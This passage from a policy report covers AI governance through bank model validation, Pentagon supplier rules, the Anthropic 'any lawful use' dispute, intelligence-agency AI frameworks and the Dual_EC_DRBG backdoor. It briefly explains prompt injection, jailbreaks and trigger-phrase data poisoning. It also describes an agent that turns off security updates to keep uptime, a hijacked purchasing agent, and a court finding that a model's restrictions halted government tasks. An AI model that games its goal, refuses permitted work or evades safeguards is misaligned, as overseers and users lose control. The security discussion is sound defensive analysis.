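JPMorgan's own task force found that the bank's model reviewers had noticed a serious weakness, which was that staff calculated VaR by hand on a series of spreadsheets. The reviewers called this error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, and nobody made sure that it did. The task force also found signs that pressure from the office had hurried the review. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had not properly tested the model and that the developer ran it himself at the portfolio manager's request, according to the extracts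 in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

One spreadsheet contained a formula error that lowered the reported VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) explains. The formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would have shown 4.8 per cent instead of about 9.5 per cent. The bank detected errors in early May and went back to the previous model, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update*.

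SR 11-7 had advice on nearly all of this. It warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to model risk, and told banks to test a revised model against the original before switching and to restrict any model with serious deficiencies. The OCC had already warned in 2000 that staff could alter a model to evade risk limits. The failure was mostly in how the guidance was applied. The reviewers had the competence to find the problem but not the influence to hold up the model until it was fixed.

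The case exposes a weakness in the norm, because outsiders can't easily see how much influence a bank's model reviewers have. JPMorgan had a review group and a recorded approval, and an examiner who looked only for those would have found them. Senate investigators reported that the OCC knew about both the breach and the new model in January and did not question them. It is also uncertain how much a better model would have helped, since the traders chose the position and managers had other warnings.

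American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million over the affair, and the OCC listed poor model risk management among the bank's failings. That gave other banks a strong reason to take their own reviewers more seriously.

### Does model validation suit AI?

Much of SR 11-7 applies regardless of how a model works. A bank can list an AI system, name someone responsible for it, have independent staff test it and limit its use without understanding every calculation inside it. The OCC's 2021 handbook took this view, saying that some AI might meet the definition of a model, although AI outputs aren't always quantitative, and that controls should be proportionate to the risk whether or not it did.

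The approach works best when machine learning does the same job as an older model. For example, a system that scores loan applicants has one purpose and produces a number, and the bank learns within a few years who repaid. Some bankers still worried that examiners would apply the guidance too mechanically. *Federal Banking Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk*, from the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, reports a concern that this could discourage the use of machine learning against money laundering.

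RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 in the Age of AI* (2026), from a company that sells compliance templates, overstates the problem when it calls effective challenge nearly impossible for opaque models. Banks have long tested vendors' products without seeing the code, and a validator can change one detail of a loan application and compare the two decisions. But she can't judge whether the developers chose sensible variables, because nobody chose them one by one. She loses much of the test of conceptual soundness and has to rely more on the other two parts of validation.

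SR 11-7 is harder to apply to general-purpose AI because it expects a bank to state a model's purpose and then check whether the model is fit for it. A bank that gives all its staff a chat assistant may not know what they use it for. Much of the output is text, which falls outside the letter's 2011 definition of a model. Often no later event, such as a loan default, shows whether an answer was right, and two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a contract summary is adequate.

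One reply is to validate each use instead of the whole model. If a bank uses the assistant only to draft loan refusal letters, it can require every letter to state the true reasons, have staff grade a random sample each week and stop using the assistant if the error rate passes a set limit. The bank then has a purpose and a measurable outcome again. The money-laundering statement supports this approach because it allowed banks to vary their tests where they lacked information about real outcomes.

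This reply is convincing for narrow uses, but it offers little help to a bank whose employees all use a general assistant, or to a developer that wants to show its model is safe for any use customers make of it. It also doesn't prevent the model from changing. SR 11-7 calls for banks to validate material changes before they take effect, but a vendor can update a model without the bank's consent. Unless the contract fixes the version or requires notice of changes, a bank that finished its tests in March could be using a different model in June.

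## What do the Pentagon and other federal buyers now require of AI suppliers?

The Pentagon wants its AI suppliers to protect their models from theft and tampering. It and other federal buyers also want some control over how the models answer and what the government may do with them. The security rules are more likely than the terms on behaviour and use to become ordinary commercial practice, but most of the security rules were still instructions from Congress in December 2026. The other terms have moved faster, and one of them led to a court fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

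### The security rules Congress ordered

Congress put the main rules into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own use of AI, and section 1513 covers its suppliers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces both as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
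|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Pentagon | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon |
| What the Pentagon must write | A department-wide security policy | A security framework, then contract requirements |
| Threats named | Malicious code in model files, tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, extraction, jailbreaks, supply chain attacks | Insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, accidental exposure, theft |
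| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Status update to Congress by 16 June 2026; none for the framework |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. Extraction means copying a model by asking it many questions. Poisoned training data can make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, so ordinary testing may miss the fault.

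Congress left the Pentagon to draft the supplier framework but required it, as far as feasible, to draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing Pentagon schemes, including CMMC, which certifies contractors' security. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable models and should give them protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command.

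The Pentagon then has to amend DFARS "or take other similar action" to make suppliers comply, which gives it some freedom in how to do so. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the requirement more narrowly, as an order to put the framework into both DFARS and CMMC.

The rules could reach well beyond defence work because Congress defined the technology to include a model's source code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Unlike the DFARS cybersecurity clause, Section 1513 has no exemption for commercial products. If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, it has only one set of weights to protect. The protection is then non-divisible, in Bradford's terms, and commercial customers also get the Pentagon's level of security.

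Section 1513, however, covers only companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon itself. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon through a cloud company may have no such agreement, and Congress did not mention subcontractors. To cover that developer, the Pentagon would have to require the cloud company to pass the section's requirements on to it.

### What the Pentagon has issued

The section 1512 policy was due in June and the report in August, but the act doesn't require the Pentagon to publish either. No contract clause under section 1513 appears to be in force, which would not be surprising, since Congress set no deadline for one and CMMC took years to reach contracts.

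The July suspension of CMMC's outside assessments complicates the plan, though section 1513 still applies and the Pentagon can write a DFARS clause without CMMC. If the Pentagon attached AI requirements to CMMC now, suppliers would mostly assess themselves, which worked badly for ordinary cybersecurity. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh added security against slower AI development, and the officials who suspended the assessments gave cost as their main reason. The first AI rules are therefore likely to be light and to let suppliers assess their own compliance.

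The Pentagon has finished its rules on a narrower subject, software that developers write with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a 37-page instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers remain responsible for code written by an AI tool, and a human has to approve AI-generated changes to anything critical to security or safety. Each project keeps a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components.

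The same instruction prohibits putting non-public code into AI services that are outside the Pentagon's systems or lack its approval. Contracts for approved services should guarantee that nobody trains outside models on government data or prompts. The instruction is addressed to the Pentagon's own components, so it binds contractors only through their contracts. But keeping a record of models takes little work, and a software firm that does it for one customer would probably do it for all of them so that its programmers don't have to work in two ways.

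The Congressional Research Service lists other AI provisions of the 2026 act in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or systems from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with waivers for some research and security work. It also ordered a Pentagon team to write a common method for assessing models' performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles.

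A Senate bill would ask much more of the largest suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to:

- tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt;
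- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

Few companies would qualify. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. But those four supply much of the market, and a developer can't easily check a model for worrying behaviour on behalf of just one of the customers who share it.

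### Truthfulness and neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

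In December 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into purchasing rules with M-26-04, its memo on the two principles. The memo relies more on documents than on tests. At a minimum, agencies should obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers. An earlier OMB memo, from April 2025, had told agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

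The Pentagon's version is a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, its director of contracting policy. He wrote that compliance is mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon adapt the wording to its own purchases. He attached a form for choosing which documents to request, along with standard language for bid invitations and contracts.

A reseller may know little about how another company trained a model, and the Pentagon accepts in its guidance that firms closer to the developer will have more information. The reseller will have to ask the developer, so the requirement can affect a developer that never bid for the contract. But large developers already publish most of these documents, and there is no agreed test of whether a model is neutral. A supplier can also change the standing instructions of a government version to alter its tone, without retraining the model. The two principles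 will probably increase paperwork more than they change commercial models.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for other agencies, proposed broader terms in March 2026. Its draft would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, extending to civilian agencies a demand the Pentagon had already made of its own suppliers. It would also forbid training on government data, take precedence over the supplier's own terms, and make the contractor responsible for the developer of the underlying model.

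### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a separate model, Claude Gov, under looser terms than commercial customers had. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a person's decision. With those two limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

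In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on how Claude could be used and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers, ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

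Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the restriction into contracts across the defence industry.

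The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a tool if the supplier may decide during an operation that the contract forbids its use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called its terms an "operational veto". He later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

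Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a similar argument about lawful military uses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, though a company could still have disputed whether a particular operation violated them.

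Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI can do in surveillance. A promise to stay within the law offers little protection where the law has gaps. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military operation.

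### Two courts, two results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who ruled on 27 August for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the law concerns covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. Lin doubted that security was the real motive, partly because Michael emailed Amodei the day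 after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulation.

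The wording of the two laws explains part of the split, but the judges also drew different conclusions from much the same facts. The best-documented refusal happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, so the episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov in a war. The majority's worry about unpredictable behaviour is reasonable, since a developer can't fully foresee how a trained model will act, but it applies to every supplier. In Lin's court the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as the government's only reason specific to Anthropic.

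The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems because the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although Lin ruled one designation and the wider bans unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

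Congress may change the law first. The fiscal 2027 defence bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*) and was still before Congress in early December. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's July hearing, mentions language in next year's bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. The prohibition's effect would depend on whether the final text amends both laws or only one.

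### Can a buyer remove a supplier's safety limits?

A buyer can remove a contractual limit if the supplier agrees, as the Pentagon did with most of the limits Anthropic had placed on it. Suppliers will also weaken the software that detects misuse. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can sometimes block a harmful request as it happens, but the monitoring in Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Restrictions that come from training are harder to remove because the developer has to produce a different model.

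Anthropic would not give up the last two limits, so the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Vincent reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". These companies may still have limits of their own. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" in February, though Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called it "safety theater" in an internal memo.

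None of this required Anthropic to loosen the limits on the commercial version of Claude. A developer can easily write different usage terms for each customer, so one that removes a limit for the Pentagon does not have to remove it for a hospital or a bank.

A supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms can also lose other business, however. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from work done for the Pentagon, but a contractor may find it simpler to stop using that supplier's products altogether. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published after the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the bans came back, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.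 Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, but even a much smaller loss would make other developers hesitate to refuse a term.

### Which terms reach commercial products

| Term | State in December 2026 | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights and training data | Ordered by Congress; apparently no clause yet | Commercial models that share them with the Pentagon's version |
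| Reports of incidents and worrying behaviour | Senate bill | Monitoring of the whole model, with reports only to the Pentagon |
| Record of AI models used to write code | In force since September | Software firms that use one process for all customers |
| No training on the customer's data | In force for the Pentagon's approved coding services | Government accounts, and business customers who ask for the same |
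| Truthfulness and neutrality | In force | The same documents for everyone; the model's instructions can differ |
| Any lawful use | Required in Pentagon AI contracts | Government contracts only |

Separate government models would limit how far the security rules spread. If a developer trains and stores the Pentagon's model separately from its commercial one, it can apply the stronger protection only to that model's weights.

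### Procurement as a form of governance

The argument for governing AI through purchasing is that it can start before Congress agrees on a general law. Vincent describes the Banks and Gillibrand bill as a way to use the Pentagon's buying power to enforce safety standards ahead of wider regulation. Crowell expected the section 1513 rules to significantly affect the general market because the Pentagon buys so much. A buyer can also fit the terms to the product and ask for information that a regulator might need a new statute to obtain. It has a reason to correct bad terms because they affect it directly.

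A buyer mainly protects itself, though, so a citizen worried about government surveillance can't expect the government's purchasing office to write limits on it. In June 2026 Michael said that AI companies have a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. That is consistent with his position on Anthropic, because an attacker's use of a model is a separate issue from the Pentagon's own use.

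Critics of governing by contract object that it excludes the public. Hegseth created the "any lawful use" requirement with a memo, and the Pentagon and Anthropic then traded draft contract language by email. The objection applies less to section 1513, because agencies normally invite public comment before they amend DFARS. However, Congress required the Pentagon only to seek collaboration with industry and academia.

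Contract terms may not last. A new secretary can withdraw a memo, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments less than a year after the scheme took effect. People outside a contract usually can't enforce it, so an American under Pentagon surveillance could not have relied on Anthropic's terms in court. The Computer and Communications Industry Association says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

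The objection about contracts applies to Anthropic's limits as well as to the Pentagon's demands. Voters did not choose the two limits, and the company could have dropped them as it dropped the others. A statute on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons would meet both sides' main complaint, since the Pentagon would not have to accept a supplier's judgement and the public would not have to depend on it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has long been a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

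## Can rules written inside intelligence agencies spread to private firms?

Intelligence agencies influence private firms mainly through what they publish, such as the AI security advice that vendors and consultants already cite. The agencies' rules on their own use of AI have had little visible effect outside government. Secrecy is part of the reason, but the main set of internal rules, from 2024, was largely public. Companies also had little reason to copy rules about asylum decisions and nuclear weapons.

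### The 2024 framework

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied it and covered AI in national security systems, whichever department ran them. It prohibited nine uses. Three of the bans largely repeated existing rights: agencies could not use AI to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully or to discriminate unlawfully. The other six prohibited agencies from using AI to:

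- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate the civilian casualties of an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning;
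- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger security, rights or safety. Examples were tracking people biometrically in real time, labelling someone a suspected terrorist and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without supervision.

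An agency that wanted to buy a system to flag employees as possible insider threats, another use on the high-impact list, first had to document the system's purpose, benefits and risks and show that it suited the job better than the alternatives. If the agency could not see the training data, it had to get a description from the vendor. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to check for harmful bias, train the operators, make particular people accountable for decisions and keep monitoring the results. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Because the system affects federal staff, the agency also had to tell employees when AI had informed a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a person.

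An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, for example if one unacceptably impeded critical operations. The public was to learn only the number of waivers. Agencies could also add to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, and put some of their additions in classified annexes.

ETO AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies the framework as applying mainly to government. The framework's clearest effect on a private firm was its request for a description of the training data, which a vendor could write once and give to every customer. Most of the other practices would have been familiar to readers of the AI RMF or the bank regulators' guidance on models. The White House encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF, so in this case the intelligence agencies were borrowing from NIST.

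### What replaced it

President Trump revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not name the framework, but it existed to carry out NSM-25, so it almost certainly lapsed too, after less than twenty months.

The new memorandum forbids the national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. It has no equivalent of the specific bans on inferring emotions or issuing unlabelled AI reports. Trump left the details to documents that officials had to produce by set dates:

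| Document | Due | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | Not specified |
| Annex on sensitive issues | 3 September 2026 | Classified |
| Strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices | 3 October 2026 | For publication after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 | Published only where appropriate |

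The governance policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, which could restore some old practices. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the White House's June directives as a more cautious turn. Klare's reading fits the June order on testing frontier models for dangerous cyber capabilities. EPIC has the better case on the government's own use of AI, because the old limits ended before the new policy was due.

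One requirement for suppliers could interest other customers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A bank that has just validated a model has a similar worry about unannounced updates. Once a developer can freeze a version for an intelligence agency, it can sell the same service to the bank.

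According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the intelligence agencies' AI policies to also cover publicly available models, including commercial ones, hosted on classified networks. Their chief AI officer must set risk-based testing standards and provide secure places to evaluate models. The act also denies the agencies authority over changes to a model for viewpoint bias. A fault that an agency finds in a public model is probably in ordinary customers' copies too, so the tests could matter to them, but only if the agency tells the developer.

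The intelligence agencies are also gaining a larger role in general AI policy. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force would have 120 days to report.

### Advice written for outsiders

The NSA collects foreign communications. It also protects national security systems and helps defence companies protect theirs, which gives it a reason to publish security advice. In April 2024 it issued advice with allied agencies on deploying AI systems securely, and in May 2025 it issued advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. On 30 April 2026 it announced guidance on AI agents for any organisation that uses them (NSA, 2026).

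Six agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They sort the risks of agentic AI into five groups and give separate advice for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents.

| Risk | How it could go wrong | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a purchasing agent that has access to payments and contracts | Minimum access; temporary credentials for important actions |
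| Design and configuration | The system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up | Check them again at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Test for loopholes; set limits that the agent cannot override |
| Structure | One agent's false output misleads the next | Separate the agents; check outputs before using them |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a payment and nobody can trace the error | Keep a shared log that agents cannot alter; assign responsibility for errors |

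The agencies' most detailed example is a purchasing agent. A company lets it approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it broad access to avoid delays. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

Under the guidance, the agent would have its own cryptographic identity and only the access its task required. A person would approve any payment above a limit, and the company's staff, rather than the agent, would decide which payments needed approval. The company would start the agent on a small task and give it more freedom as it proved reliable. It would also be able to return to an earlier version.

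The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Companies are likely to ignore this advice first, because much of an agent's commercial value comes from larger jobs. Chief executives will more readily accept separate identities and protected logs, because these let the company keep using the agent.

Much of this is ordinary computer security, and the agencies advise managing AI within existing security frameworks. They refer readers to NIST's work on zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request, even those from inside it. They also use lists of attacks from two nonprofits, OWASP and MITRE. NIST and the NSA similarly call for limited access and monitored connections in their October practices on AI incidents.

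### Signs of adoption

Security vendors quickly began referring to the agent guidance. Xage's *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise* includes a table matching the company's products to the recommendations. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the research company Forrester linked the guidance to its own security framework, AEGIS. It expected organisations beyond government and critical infrastructure to adopt the guidance. These publications are evidence that vendors expect customers to recognise the guidance, but weaker evidence that customers follow it, because both firms have something to sell.

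*CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI*, from Kiteworks, another security vendor, cites the company's own forecast, in which 63 per cent of organisations could not enforce limits on an agent's purpose and 60 per cent could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks calls this a "compliance gap", which overstates the problem because the guidance is voluntary. If the figures are roughly right, though, most organisations were far from meeting it.

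A clause in a civilian contract or a question on an insurer's form would be much better evidence, but neither seems to have appeared yet. Even with such evidence, a company that gives its AI agents minimal access might have taken the idea from the NSA, NIST or a security course ten years ago.

Definitions are easier to trace, and they have come from both intelligence agencies and NIST. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) cites the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to define a frontier model. A Senate draft on testing such models, from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), relies partly on a NIST publication to define attacks on AI. Mark Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the intelligence agencies were an obvious alternative source.

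### What gets past secrecy

The NSA's new test for frontier models is a useful case for judging how much secrecy matters. The agency's director uses the classified cyberattack tests from the June order to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can refuse to give the government early access, but they cannot opt out of the assessment, and the government might not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

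A company can't design a model to stay below a threshold it has never seen, but it could infer roughly where the threshold is from the NSA's decisions. For example, the NSA might label one version of a model as covered and clear a slightly weaker one. A small developer that never submits a model wouldn't get this information, and competitors would have no reason to share it.

Joint work can pass on more than a label does. NSPM-11 directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centres. An engineer who takes part in such an attack can't publish the classified parts, but she can fix the weakness that the NSA's team used. The commercial product may then be safer without anyone outside knowing why.

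Such contacts are growing. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to frontier developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean only that NSA staff use a company's ordinary service, which would teach the company little.

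People who change jobs carry practices too. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024, a few months after retiring as the NSA's director. The NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, now outside government, contributed to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. These moves put people who know the agency's habits where they can recommend them, and a habit such as asking who can read the logs doesn't need to be declassified first. Neither move proves that a company adopted an NSA rule.

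Secrecy slows the spread of rules and limits it to firms with direct contacts in the agencies, but doesn't stop it. Secrecy also makes the spread hard to verify, because a company that adopts a classified practice can't cite its source. Outsiders have to trust that the practice is sound, and the NSA has damaged that trust before.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slow, and it used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. There was no public explanation of how the NSA had chosen them.

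The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. Multiplying a point by *s* is easy, but finding *s* from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator releases most of one coordinate of the point *sQ* as its random output and uses a coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed how this could hide a back door. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept the number *d*. That person could take an output, try at most 65,536 values for the missing bits to recover *sQ*, and multiply by *d*:

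*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result gives the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. Without *d*, the same numbers look random.

Most cryptographers avoided the method after that, but NIST left it in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million under an NSA contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had meant to weaken the product. The NSA has never confirmed that it kept *d*, although its former research director later said it was regrettable that the agency had continued to support the method after 2007.

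The rule had spread even though part of it was secret, because anyone could read the instructions and NIST had endorsed them. It also endangered its adopters in a way the NSA presumably did not intend. Juniper Networks had used the method in its firewalls with its own value of *Q*. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with the code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q*, which could let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic.

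NIST removed the method in 2015. By then, an outside review had advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Distrust of the NSA persisted, and in 2018 the international standards body ISO declined to add two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, to its standard for small devices. Experts from several allied countries had questioned the NSA's motives, although nobody had found a back door in either cipher.

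The NSA has had more success with work that outsiders could check. In 2000 it released SELinux, an addition to the Linux operating system that enforces access rules users cannot override, much as the Orange Book's B1 class had required. Few commercial buyers had wanted B1, but SELinux was free and programmers could read its code. Linux's developers included it in 2003, and Google later made it a standard part of Android, so billions of people now use phones with access controls derived from a military security rule.

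Even a rule for classified systems can spread this way. In 2022 the NSA published a list of encryption methods that should resist quantum computers and set dates by which national security systems must use them. The agency took the general-purpose methods from NIST's public competition, where cryptographers around the world had spent years trying to break the candidates. Makers of chips and network equipment now advertise compliance to all their customers, because making a separate civilian chip would cost more than it saved.

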